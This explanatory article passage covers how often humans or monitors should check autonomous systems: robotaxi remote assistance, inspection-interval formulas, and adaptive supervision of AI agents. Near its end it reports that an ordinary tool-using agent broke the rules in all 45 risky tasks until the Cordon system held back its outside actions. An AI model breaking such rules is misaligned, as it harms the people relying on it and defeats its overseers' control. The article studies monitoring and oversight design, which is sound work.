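Nobody outside the companies can check whether the real gaps are long enough. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote assistance, and all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued in reply that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its system's performance, because the car resolves most questions itself before an agent answers. That is a fair point about how well the cars drive, but outsiders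 still need the number to judge whether 70 people are enough.

The companies were more open about one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The whole check takes longer because the person must also understand the scene and reply.

| Company | One-way latency | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
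| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Motional, from car to agent | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard setting a limit for remote advice. It criticises Waymo in particular for using agents in the Philippines, whose latency is two-thirds higher than that of US agents.

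For advice, however, the extra 100 ms matters much less than the person's response time. Waymo told Markey that its cars get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 67 m before it gets the answer, and the longer connection to the Philippines adds about 3 m for the round trip. No remote agent, wherever they are based, could prevent a collision with somebody who steps into the road. Waymo agrees and leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

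People often become involved only after an incident. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries, and a remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services.

Network delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely, which Tesla allows as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 m in 300 ms. Like the example robot near a person, the car moves slowly enough for its monitor to keep up.

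### When the person gives the wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a human agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

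The car had been the first vehicle to stop, so in this case the human check replaced a safe action with an unsafe one. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent, who was in Michigan, answered incorrectly. Distance was probably not the reason. The car was standing still, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would have made little difference unless the picture was out of date.

Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, a month before the Austin car sent its question, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

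All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This protection works when the car can detect the danger itself. Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But a car asks for help when it is uncertain, and it cannot reliably reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle itself. The car in Austin, for example, asked because it wasn't sure that the bus's signals were active.

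The companies' other assurance is more convincing. If no answer arrives or the connection fails, their cars are supposed to put themselves in a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a safe state that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip, for example by pulling over or coming to a controlled stop. Aurora requires that a missing answer not affect a truck's safety, and says the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Motional told Markey that its cars usually stop or slow down a lot before asking, and can wait for staff to arrive in person if remote advice doesn't solve the problem.

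With this design, a slow answer mostly causes delay, as a slow pre-execution check does. The design assumes that the car can always find somewhere safe to stop. A car that stops in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine has not reached a safe state, and it may need a person's advice to get out of the way. Being able to stop safely also doesn't protect against a wrong answer that arrives promptly.

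Regulators have been slow to set requirements. In March 2026, Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). In July, the US government was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

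*Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reported on 30 July that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years. NHTSA was still creating performance requirements at the time. Nobody on board such a car can steer it if the driving system makes a mistake and sends no request for help.

### Hazards a person can guard against

In the example warehouse, a remote supervisor is far too slow to prevent a collision or stop the arm's swing, but has enough time to respond to problems with the battery or the leaning stack.

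But a supervisor who only answers requests would probably miss both of these slower hazards. Nothing would prompt the robot to request help with a battery it has left behind, or with a stack in which each new box looks well placed. Relying on requests assumes that the machine can detect when it needs help. In Tempe, the driving system tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency, so a request would have reached a remote agent too late to help.

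Requests from the robot work well when it can detect that it is uncertain and wait safely, for example in front of a blocked aisle or an unreadable label. The battery needs a thermal camera that alerts the supervisor regardless of what the robot reports. The stack needs scheduled looks. If the robot stacks fast enough for the stack to fall after five minutes, and the supervisor takes up to a minute to judge the stack and pause the robot, the looks can be at most four minutes apart. A timer should prompt each look, and the robot should stop adding boxes if the supervisor doesn't respond.

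## Choosing the cheapest interval that is still safe

The supervisor watching the leaning stack must check it at least every four minutes, but checking more often might cost less overall, depending on what each check costs, how often stacks go wrong and how quickly the losses grow. Maintenance engineers have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, because factories also have faults that stay hidden until somebody checks.

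### Balancing checks against late detection

The best-known solution comes from *Optimum Checking Procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963), and *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) summarises its model. In this model, a machine develops a fault at a random time, and only a check can reveal it. The operator pays for each check and for the time the fault goes undetected.

Suppose the example robot's label reader occasionally fails, and the robot starts putting boxes on the wrong shelves. This happens once every 200 hours on average, and each hour of misplaced boxes costs the warehouse $300 in staff time. A vision-language model can check the shelves for $0.002. If c is the cost of a check, λ the fault rate and k the loss per undetected hour, the average cost per hour is:

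c/T + λkT/2

Here c/T is the cost of checking, and λkT/2 is the cost of finding faults late. A fault can begin at any moment between two checks, so it lasts for half an interval on average before the next check. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives the square-root rule:

cheapest T = √(2c/λk)

For the label reader, this is about 3.1 minutes.

| Interval | Checks, per 100 hours | Late detection, per 100 hours | Total |
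|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $12.00 | $1.25 | $13.25 |
| 3.1 minutes | $3.87 | $3.88 | $7.75 |
| 6 minutes | $2.00 | $7.50 | $9.50 |
| 15 minutes | $0.80 | $18.75 | $19.55 |
| 1 hour | $0.20 | $75.00 | $75.20 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, so the designer doesn't need precise figures. The same formula gives the five-minute interval for the packing station, where the loss also grew steadily between checks.

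The formula is this simple because it assumes a constant fault rate, so no period needs more checks than another. It also assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the time a fault goes undetected, which is reasonable for misplaced boxes but not for a fire. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains that the average delay of half an interval is an approximation. The approximation works here because the robot runs for thousands of intervals between faults. Finally, the formula assumes that each check is perfect and instantaneous. A few seconds of latency would add the same small cost at every interval, so the cheapest interval would stay the same, but the longest safe interval would be shorter.

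The most important assumption is that only a check can reveal the fault. Sengupta's *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* (1980) covers machines that eventually show symptoms without a check. If the symptoms always appear after a fixed delay, checks are worth their cost only when that delay is longer than the square-root rule's interval, which is 3.1 minutes here. If a worker at the packing station always noticed misplaced boxes after two minutes, the warehouse would do best not to check at all.

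### Defects that are visible before they fail

The delay-time model, which A. H. Christer developed in the 1980s, suits hazards that cost nothing at first and then a great deal. A damaged battery, for example, costs nothing while it heats up but a great deal once it burns, whereas the cost of misplaced boxes grows a little every minute. *Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model* (Cerone, 1990) describes the delay time as the period from when an inspection could first detect a defect until the item fails. If failure means passing the point of no return, the delay time is the hazard onset time.

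The model divides a machine's working life into a period without a defect and a period with a detectable one. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (Drent, Kapodistria and Resing, 2019) reports that two working states were usually sufficient in studies using real oil and vibration data.

Suppose the delay times follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. This means that a damaged battery which has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next second. The share of damaged batteries that fail before the next check is then:

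1 − (1 − e^(−T/μ)) / (T/μ)

| Interval | Batteries that fail before the next check, if μ is 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 21% |
| 10 minutes | 37% |

Each extra check helps less than the one before. Cerone considered a machine whose defect appears at a random time in the first 10 time units and leads to failure 2 units later on average. With the best spacing for each number of inspections, the calculated chance that the machine would still work after 8 units was 40% with no inspections, 51% with one, 59% with two, 65% with three and 69% with four.

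To find the cheapest interval, let L be the fixed loss from each failure. When T is much shorter than μ, the share of failures is close to T/2μ, so the cost per hour is c/T + λLT/2μ and the best interval is:

cheapest T = √(2cμ/λL)

If a battery fire costs L = $20,000, the robot shelves one damaged battery every 200 hours and each check costs $0.002, the cheapest interval is 9.3 s. The warehouse then spends about $0.77 an hour on checks and loses the same amount on average to fires. About one damaged battery in 130 still catches fire between checks. Money is a reasonable measure of burnt stock, but L is harder to set when the harm is irreversible.

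If somebody needs 40 s to reach the shelf after an alarm, 6.4% of the batteries pass the point of no return in that time, however often the camera checks. This latency costs another $6.45 an hour on average, so the warehouse would gain more from getting somebody to the shelf faster than from any change to the interval.

### Why faster hazards need the safety limit

As the onset time gets shorter, the longest safe interval shrinks in proportion, apart from latency, while the cheapest interval shrinks only with the square root of the onset time. The table starts with the damaged battery, whose onset time is 10 minutes on average and 2 minutes in the fastest credible case. It then shortens every onset time by the same factor, keeping latency at zero and the other figures unchanged.

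| Onset times | Longest safe interval | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|
| As for the battery | 120 s | 9.3 s |
| One tenth as long | 12 s | 2.9 s |
| One hundredth as long | 1.2 s | 0.93 s |
| One six-hundredth as long | 0.2 s | 0.38 s |

The cheapest interval is shorter than the longest safe one for the slow hazards, but nearly twice as long for the fastest. (The full formula gives 0.44 s in the last row, because T is no longer much shorter than μ.) An operator who makes the robot faster and still sets the interval by cost could therefore end up with an unsafe interval.

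The cost falls steadily as T increases towards the cheapest interval, so the designer can calculate the cheapest interval and the longest safe one, then use the shorter. The safety limit can also be the shorter one when checks are expensive. If a worker with a handheld thermometer made each battery check for $1, the cheapest interval would be about four minutes, but the longest safe one would still be 80 s. Checking every 80 s would cost $45 an hour, so the designer would have good reason to buy a thermal camera.

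However, the two columns are based on different assumptions about how quickly a damaged battery can fail. With exponential delays and a mean of ten minutes, 18% of damaged batteries would fail in less than two minutes, the time the designer had treated as the fastest credible case. If two minutes really is the minimum, perfect checks every 80 s catch every battery, and checking every 9.3 s takes more than eight times as many checks for no benefit. If the exponential distribution is closer to the truth, no interval is guaranteed to catch every battery, and 9.3 s is a sensible compromise. The designer therefore needs data on the batteries that heat up fastest.

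### The half-interval rule

Maintenance engineers often use a simpler rule. They call the time from a detectable potential failure (P) to a functional failure (F) the P-F interval, and they repeat inspections at intervals half that long. The rule is common in reliability-centred maintenance (RCM), a method for deciding which maintenance each part of a machine needs. If the P-F interval is constant, engineers find the defect while at least half of the interval remains.

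For the fastest credible battery, half the P-F interval is 60 s. This is a little stricter than the 80 s limit because it leaves 60 s for a response that takes only 40 s. If the response took 90 s, the rule would still give 60 s, but the longest safe interval would be 30 s. The rule also fails when applied to the average P-F interval. With an average of ten minutes, it gives a check every five minutes, and 21% of the batteries would fail before the next check if their P-F intervals were exponentially distributed.

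The half-interval rule scales proportionally, as the longest safe interval does, but it doesn't account for the cost of checks and failures. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* describes the rule as entirely appropriate for low-risk failures, but recommends a calculation when a failure could injure people or a check might miss the defect.

The US Naval Air Systems Command's maintenance manual, *Naval Aviation RCM Process*, also separates safety from cost. When a failure could kill or severely injure someone, engineers set the inspection interval from the highest acceptable probability of failure. They compare costs only among the options that meet this requirement. When a failure threatens neither safety nor the environment, they choose by cost and the effect on operations.

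### Checks that miss faults or raise false alarms

Suppose each check detects an existing fault with probability p, independently of the other checks. The average delay before detection rises from T/2 to:

T(1/p − 1/2)

If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting a fault, the average delay is 1.5 intervals, three times as long as with perfect checks. For the misplaced boxes, this reduces the cheapest interval from 3.1 to 1.8 minutes. With a 90% detection rate, the cheapest interval falls only slightly, to 2.8 minutes.

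Missed faults have a larger effect on safety. The number of checks that must fit into the P-F interval is:

n = ln(acceptable probability of missing the defect) / ln(1 − p)

Reliabilityweb applies this NAVAIR formula to a structure with 12 hidden bolts that might collapse if four came apart, which the team in the example expects to happen two years after the first bolt loosens. An inspector notices a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the acceptable probability is 1 in 100,000. The formula then requires five inspections in two years, or one every 0.4 years, compared with one a year under the half-interval rule. The article describes the acceptable probability as the annual chance of collapse, but the formula calculates the chance that every inspection misses a bolt that has already loosened, so the interval is cautious if bolts rarely loosen.

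For the battery, the checks have to fit into the 80 s left after subtracting latency. With a 90% detection rate per check and an acceptable overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000, three checks are enough, so the camera must check about every 27 s. With a 50% detection rate, the camera needs ten checks, one every 8 s.

Both formulas fail if the monitor has a blind spot. If the camera cannot detect a hot battery behind a metal box, checking more often will not help. With independent misses, five checks at a 90% detection rate miss 1 defect in 100,000. If 1% of defects are in a blind spot, the same checks miss at least 1 in 100, a thousand times as many. Blind spots are a serious concern with AI monitors, because a model that gets one image of a scene wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. More frequent checks would not have made the general models reliable when they performed close to chance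 at detecting that a robot had put a book in the wrong compartment. A different kind of check, such as a worker who walks past the shelves once an hour, can find faults that the model always misses.

False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the cheapest interval. If a check raises a false alarm with probability a, and each false alarm costs F, the designer can replace the cost of a check, c, with c + aF. Suppose one check in 100 wrongly stops the robot, and each stop costs $5. The effective cost of a check rises from 0.2 cents to 5.2 cents, and the cheapest interval for misplaced boxes grows from 3.1 to almost 16 minutes. Most of the cost of checking then comes from unnecessary stops, so a more accurate monitor could save more money than a cheaper one. The longest safe interval doesn't change, so an operator who can't tolerate the false alarms at that interval has to improve the monitor or slow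 the robot down.

Kaio and Osaki also found that when checks can miss faults, the operator should wait less time between later checks than before the first, because a fault may be present even after a check finds nothing. In one of their examples, each check misses 10% of faults, and the first comes after 15.1 time units and the later ones every 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for checks that are imperfect and also take time.

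### Checking more often when the risk is higher

*An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance* (Adachi and Nishida, 1983) points out that evenly spaced checks are best only if the fault rate is constant. The rate can change as machines wear out, or because a warehouse is far busier at some hours than at others.

Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified the problem by replacing separate checks with a density, n(t), the number of checks per unit of time at time t. When the loss grows in proportion to undetected time, the best density is:

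n(t) = √(k r(t) / 2c)

Here r(t) is the fault rate at time t for a machine that still works. When the fault rate is constant, the formula reduces to the square-root rule. If the rate quadruples, the interval should halve. If new software makes the example robot's label reader nine times as likely to fail on the software's first day, the cheapest interval that day is about one minute instead of 3.1 minutes.

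Kaio and Osaki compared the exact schedule with three approximations, including one based on Keller's density. In their example, a machine lasted 200 time units on average and became more likely to fail as it aged. The exact schedule placed the first check after 123 units and the next four at intervals of 77, 70, 67 and 65. The approximate schedules cost at most 0.5% more. Because the approximations are also easier to calculate, an exact solution is rarely worth the effort.

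The gaps also shrink when operators renew a machine before it fails. Adachi and Nishida chose check times to maximise the share of time an ageing machine was available, when each check stopped it briefly. In their example, the first check came after 12.9% of the machine's average lifetime, the second after another 6.9%, and the third after another 6.0%. If the machine still worked at the third check, it received preventive maintenance.

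A schedule can also depend on what the last check found. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) uses the worst damage found at one inspection to set the time of the next. In its example, the first inspection comes after 3,000 hours, and the system is replaced if any damage exceeds 5 mm. Inspections are always at least 1,000 hours apart, because the formula could otherwise require infinitely many in a finite time, as some self-triggered schedules can.

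Using different schedules for different parts can save money too. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) groups a ship's compartments and gives each group its own inspection times. In its calculations, this cost less than the best fixed interval for the whole ship, and both cost much less than current practice. Similarly, it would make sense to check a warehouse's shelves of batteries more often than its shelves of towels.

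### Adaptive schedules for AI agents

In 2026, researchers applied similar ideas to AI agents that write code or documents. These agents can wait during a check, and people can usually discard their mistakes, so the results do not show how well the schedules would work for a robot.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that fix software bugs. The monitor first checks the agent after five steps. If the agent is doing well or has made only minor mistakes, the monitor gives advice and makes the next interval two steps longer, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed step, makes the agent try again and resets the interval to five.

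The researchers tested Cadence on 300 bug-fixing tasks. One agent solved 17% without a monitor and 42% with Cadence. To find out how much the schedule contributed, they combined the same interventions with fixed intervals.

| Schedule | Tasks solved | Checks per task | Million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.45 | 1.18 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.03 | 1.20 |
| Cadence, starting at 5 steps | 42.33% | 5.90 | 1.03 |
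| Every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.07 | 1.03 |

The adaptive schedule mostly saved tokens. With a fixed interval of five steps, the agent solved almost as many tasks but used 17% more tokens. With checks every three steps, it solved a few more, but the difference from Cadence was not statistically significant. Relaxing the checks faster lost much of their benefit. When the interval grew by four steps after each good check instead of two, the share of solved tasks fell to 37%, and with six it fell to 34%.

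Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, derive a different schedule for people who review an agent's work. They prove that, with a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should stay the same or grow, because each review takes more effort than the last as there is more finished work to read. The gaps should be almost equal if this effort is negligible, and all the reviews should come at the start if it rises very steeply.

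In one experiment, an AI model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers in ten stages, and another model simulated the human reviewer. Reviews at growing intervals, after stages 1, 4 and 9, led to an average quality score of 5.06 out of 10. Evenly spaced reviews, after stages 2, 5 and 8, led to a score of 5.01, a difference well within the uncertainty. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 led to a score of 5.05, but the reviewer had to read 60% more text than with the growing intervals.

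This schedule doesn't suit the leaning stack. One camera image shows thirty boxes about as easily as five, so later checks take no more effort. The danger also increases as the stack grows, which is a reason to shorten the gaps between checks. The principle would fit better if the supervisor had to watch a recording of the whole job at each review.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask how supervision should respond to recent mistakes. In their model, each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents, as when a coding agent bases its next step on a false belief. They found some support for this in records of real agents. Incident history improved predictions for 78 coding sessions reserved for testing, although those sessions contained only 52 incidents and the labels were provisional.

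A control policy trained in simulation decided when a person should take over and how carefully to check. It increased supervision after incidents and reduced it during quiet periods. The person spent more time in control when incidents had a stronger tendency to cause others. When the AI started in control, the person was in control 0.9% of the time with this tendency at half its standard strength, 46% at standard strength and 74% at one and a half times.

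This fits Keller's formula. If an incident makes another nine times as likely, the monitor should check three times as often until the risk subsides. In the model, the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, but Yan and colleagues note that delays could let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over. Their method controls only how likely a handover is at each moment, so they say it is not an emergency stop. Critical incidents may need an immediate override.

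Cadence shortens the interval only after a check finds trouble, so if the interval has grown to 20 steps, the agent may take 19 unchecked steps before the monitor can react. For a robot, the maximum interval, measured in seconds, must not exceed the longest safe interval, however well the robot has behaved.

### When nobody knows the fault rate

All the cost formulas need a fault rate, and nobody has a reliable one for a new AI agent. The agent may have run for only a few hundred hours, and a software update or a new kind of box can make even the data from those hours irrelevant.

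Not knowing the fault rate is less of a problem for safety than for cost, because the longest safe interval does not depend on it. A designer who does not know how often people step in front of the robot can still calculate how quickly the sensor must detect them.

The square root also reduces the effect on cost of errors in the estimated fault rate. If the true fault rate for misplaced boxes is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice the best one and the total cost is 25% higher than necessary. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the cost is 74% higher. If it is wrong by a factor of 100, the warehouse pays about five times as much as it needs to.

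When no failures have been recorded and there is no better basis for an estimate, NAVAIR allows engineers to assume one failure. If the example robot has run for 500 hours without a label-reader fault, the assumed rate is one per 500 hours, and the cheapest interval is 4.9 minutes. A more cautious approach is to use the highest rate that is plausible given the record. At 95% confidence, that is about three faults per 500 hours, which gives an interval of 2.8 minutes. Mengert, Davin and Weinstock developed procedures for the US Federal Railroad Administration in which the time between inspections also depends on a specified confidence level.

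Successful monitoring also makes the records misleading. NAVAIR warns that if maintenance already prevents failures, service records do not show how many would have happened without it. An operator who counts only fires might conclude that batteries are harmless and stop checking them. The robot's records should therefore also include every damaged battery that somebody removed before it caught fire.

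Keller also gave a minimax solution, which minimizes the worst possible cost when the probability of failure is unknown. In a simple version for an eight-hour shift with at most one fault, each interval is shorter than the last by c/k. The intervals shrink because the warehouse has already paid for many checks by the time a late fault occurs, so the fault itself must add less to the total cost.

For misplaced boxes, c/k is only 0.024 s, so the minimax schedule starts with an interval of about 37 s and needs about 1,550 checks per shift. Checks and losses together cost at most about $3.10, whenever the fault occurs. A fixed interval of 3.1 minutes costs only $0.31 in checks per shift, but a fault just after a check would cost over $15. The minimax schedule is worth its cost in a robot's first weeks, when warehouse staff know almost nothing about its faults, but becomes wasteful once records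 show that faults are rare.

### Relaxing the checks after good behaviour

Maintenance engineers often lengthen intervals after good results. Efficient Plant's *Selecting Accurate PM Task Frequencies* describes this as age exploration. If a fan motor is overhauled every three years, staff record the condition of each part at the first overhaul and lengthen the next interval if the parts are in good condition. The method works because wear builds up gradually, so a motor with little wear after three years will probably last a while longer.

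A clean check of an AI agent provides less information. Putting 500 boxes on the correct shelves doesn't show how the example robot will handle a label it has never read. Even with a constant fault rate, a short period without faults is weak evidence of reliability. A robot that develops a fault every 200 hours on average has an 82% chance of working a 40-hour week without one. A robot ten times as reliable has a 98% chance. The warehouse would need about 6,000 hours without a fault to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one per 2,000 hours.

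Longer intervals can also hide the evidence that would justify shortening them. If the robot sometimes blocks a fire exit for a minute, a monitor that checks every ten minutes will record fewer incidents than one that checks every two. An operator who takes the lower count as a sign of improvement may extend the interval again. To avoid this, the operator should sometimes check more often for a period, preferably one chosen at random, and compare the results.

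An operator can still check less often for hazards that cost only money, provided that the interval grows slowly and returns to its starting value after a software update, a new type of goods or an incident. For collisions and battery fires, the interval cannot grow past the longest safe interval, because a year without accidents does not give a person in the aisle more time before the robot reaches them.

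## Adjusting for harm that can or cannot be undone

Whether a hazard costs only money depends largely on whether somebody can undo the harm. To judge this, a designer can ask whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how much that would cost and how long it would remain possible. The table shows the answers for four accidents, with illustrative costs.

| Harm | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Cost | For how long? |
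|---|---|---|---|
| A box on the wrong shelf | Yes | $1 of staff time | Until somebody ships the box |
| A litre of spilled solvent | Partly: staff can clean the floor but not recover the solvent | $300 | A few minutes, before it soaks into cartons or reaches a drain |
| A cut power cable | Its function, by fitting a new cable | $500, plus losses while the power is off | Indefinitely, but the losses grow every minute |
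| An injured person | Not reliably | No sum restores a person's health | First aid works best within minutes, but it limits the injury rather than undoing it |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set stricter conditions for AI agents that use software tools. An agent can restore a state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and can bring it back without help, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For the box, this means that the robot knows where the box came from and can reach it, and that no customer has received it. Cutting the cable is what Waghmare and Sufi call compensable, meaning that a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent of the original state at a limited cost.

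The name of an action is a poor guide to whether anyone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Physical surroundings also affect whether an action can be undone. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a simulated arm learned to push objects around a table with nobody there to reset the scene. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a shelf just below the edge, objects left the table as often, but the arm could always reach them.

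Undoing a mistake can also cause new harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that somebody else had since edited, those edits disappeared every time. Similarly, a robot that pulls a misplaced box out of a stack may bring down the boxes people have since put on top. Gao and colleagues warn that moving a robot's arm back to its previous position doesn't restore the scene. If a cap slips while a robot is closing a vial, the threads may already be partly disengaged, so the robot should first support the vial and look again.

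Designers should test reversibility by staging mistakes and trying to undo them, because judgement alone is unreliable. *Can You Undo It?* reports that when one of its two authors reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts. Shaik and Venkataraman asked Qwen2-VL, an older vision-language model, to judge from camera images whether a situation was recoverable. The model scored 0.52 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

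### What reversibility does to the interval

The cheapest interval for the damaged battery was 9.3 s, assuming that a fire costs $20,000. If each battery sat in its own steel case, so that staff could undo all the damage from a fire for $200, the loss would be a hundred times smaller. The cheapest interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so it would be ten times longer, or 93 s.

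This interval exceeds the safe maximum of 80 s, and about 7% of damaged batteries would burn before the next check. That risk is acceptable if the only result is a ruined case, but not if somebody might be standing nearby.

The repair also has to be dependable. If it fails one time in ten and the fire then costs the full $20,000, the average loss is about $2,200 and the cheapest interval between checks falls to 28 s. Failed repairs account for about $2,000 of that loss, so a designer should find out how often the repair fails before working out its price more precisely.

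When a mistake can be fixed cheaply only for a limited time, checks must be frequent enough to catch it within that time. Suppose staff can move a box out of the wrong delivery cage for $1, but retrieving it costs $80 once the lorry has left. If every box waits at least 30 minutes before the lorry leaves, and staff need five minutes to find and move one, a check every 25 minutes catches every mistake in time.

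Averaging costs in this way is the wrong method when the loss is a life. Suppose somebody steps in front of the example robot once in a million hours, every collision is fatal, and the operator values a life at $10 million. Without checks, collisions cost an average of $10 an hour. To stop for a person who appears 2.0 m away, the robot must be checked every 0.265 s. At $0.002 a check, that costs about $27 an hour, so the cheapest choice is not to check at all.

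The arithmetic is correct, but it treats a death as a large expense that the operator can spread over a million hours. The person who dies bears the loss and gets none of the savings. The longest safe interval avoids this problem because it stays at 0.265 s however rarely people step out. Safety engineers accept small risks of death but, like NAVAIR, they set a limit on that risk before they compare costs.

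### Holding back what nobody can recall

Computer scientists have long dealt with actions that a program cannot take back. In rollback recovery, a program regularly saves its state to storage that survives a crash, and after a failure it restarts from a saved state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that the outside world cannot be rolled back. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Before a program sends any output, it must therefore ensure that the state that produced the output can be recovered, whatever fails later. Solving this problem, known as the output commit problem, delays the output and slows the program down.

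Output commit in this original sense protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends it to AI agents that use software tools. The system makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the files, queues messages and other outside actions, and releases them only after checking the whole task. In 45 risky tasks, an ordinary agent broke the rules every time, and defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 of the violations. Cordon stopped all 45, although with so few tasks its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. A warehouse can do the same by letting the robot fill a delivery cage and checking the whole cage before the lorry takes it.

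A program also has to decide how often to save its state. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the usual answer, the Young/Daly formula:

time between saves = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

This is the same square-root rule as for misplaced boxes, except that time spent saving replaces the cost of checks, and work repeated after a crash replaces the cost of late detection. If the example robot needs 2 s to save its map and task list and its computer crashes every 100 hours, it should save every 20 minutes. It then loses about 0.3% of its time to saving and repeated work.

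Restoring a saved state resets the robot's memory but doesn't move boxes back to where they were. It can even make things worse, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains. If an agent obtains a new access credential, fails before recording it and returns to an earlier state, it requests a second one. Similarly, a robot that poured a dose of solvent just before a crash could pour it again, so it should check the container before it resumes.

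Late detection also matters more in the physical world than in software. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the best time between saves stays almost the same even if a program discovers its errors late, provided that the delay is short compared with the time between errors. The delay adds a roughly constant amount of lost work per error, which saving more often would not reduce. In a warehouse, the same delay might take a battery past its point of no return. A designer can therefore use the Young/Daly formula to decide how often the robot should save its map, but not how often a camera should check the shelf.

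### Choosing between checks and limits

To decide how to guard an act, a designer can compare how long the act takes to become irreversible with the longest the monitor could take to respond, which is 4.1 s for HD-Guard at one image a second. If the example robot's arm cuts a packing strap in 0.2 s, that monitor cannot stop it from cutting a cable by mistake once the blade has started to move.

| Situation | Safeguard | Example |
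|---|---|---|
| The act stays reversible for longer than the monitor needs | Periodic checks | Putting a box on a shelf |
| It becomes irreversible sooner, but the monitor can judge it beforehand | Pre-execution check | Cutting a strap that might be a cable |
| Something dangerous could happen after the act has started | Speed or force limit | Driving where people walk |
| Mistakes become visible only during or after the act | Smaller act, or a delay before the result is final | Pouring solvent, dispatching a parcel |

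A pre-execution check is not enough for driving because someone may walk into the aisle after the camera takes the image. The robot also needs to drive slowly enough for its proximity sensor to stop it in time.

The robot could pour a litre of the solvent in 50 ml portions over a tray that holds 100 ml, with a check after each portion. If one check missed a spill, the tray would still hold the next portion. Delaying the parcel's dispatch by half an hour would give an ordinary periodic check time to find a mistake.

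An agent still needs limits when its monitor detects danger well. Shaik and Venkataraman also trained a safety monitor to predict when the simulated arm would push a cube off the table. In one of the hardest settings, the monitor scored 0.976 at detecting the danger, yet the cube fell in 95% of runs with or without it. Even a version given exact information about which situations were recoverable did no better, because the arm could not reach around the sliding cube to block it. A gentler push or the shelf below the edge would have helped more than a better monitor.

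A pre-execution check should also test whether the robot could still reach a safe state after the move. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a move can be acceptable in itself yet leave the robot's controller with no safe way to finish the task. For example, the robot might lift a box safely but be unable to lower it without hitting something.

### Reading an action chunk before it runs

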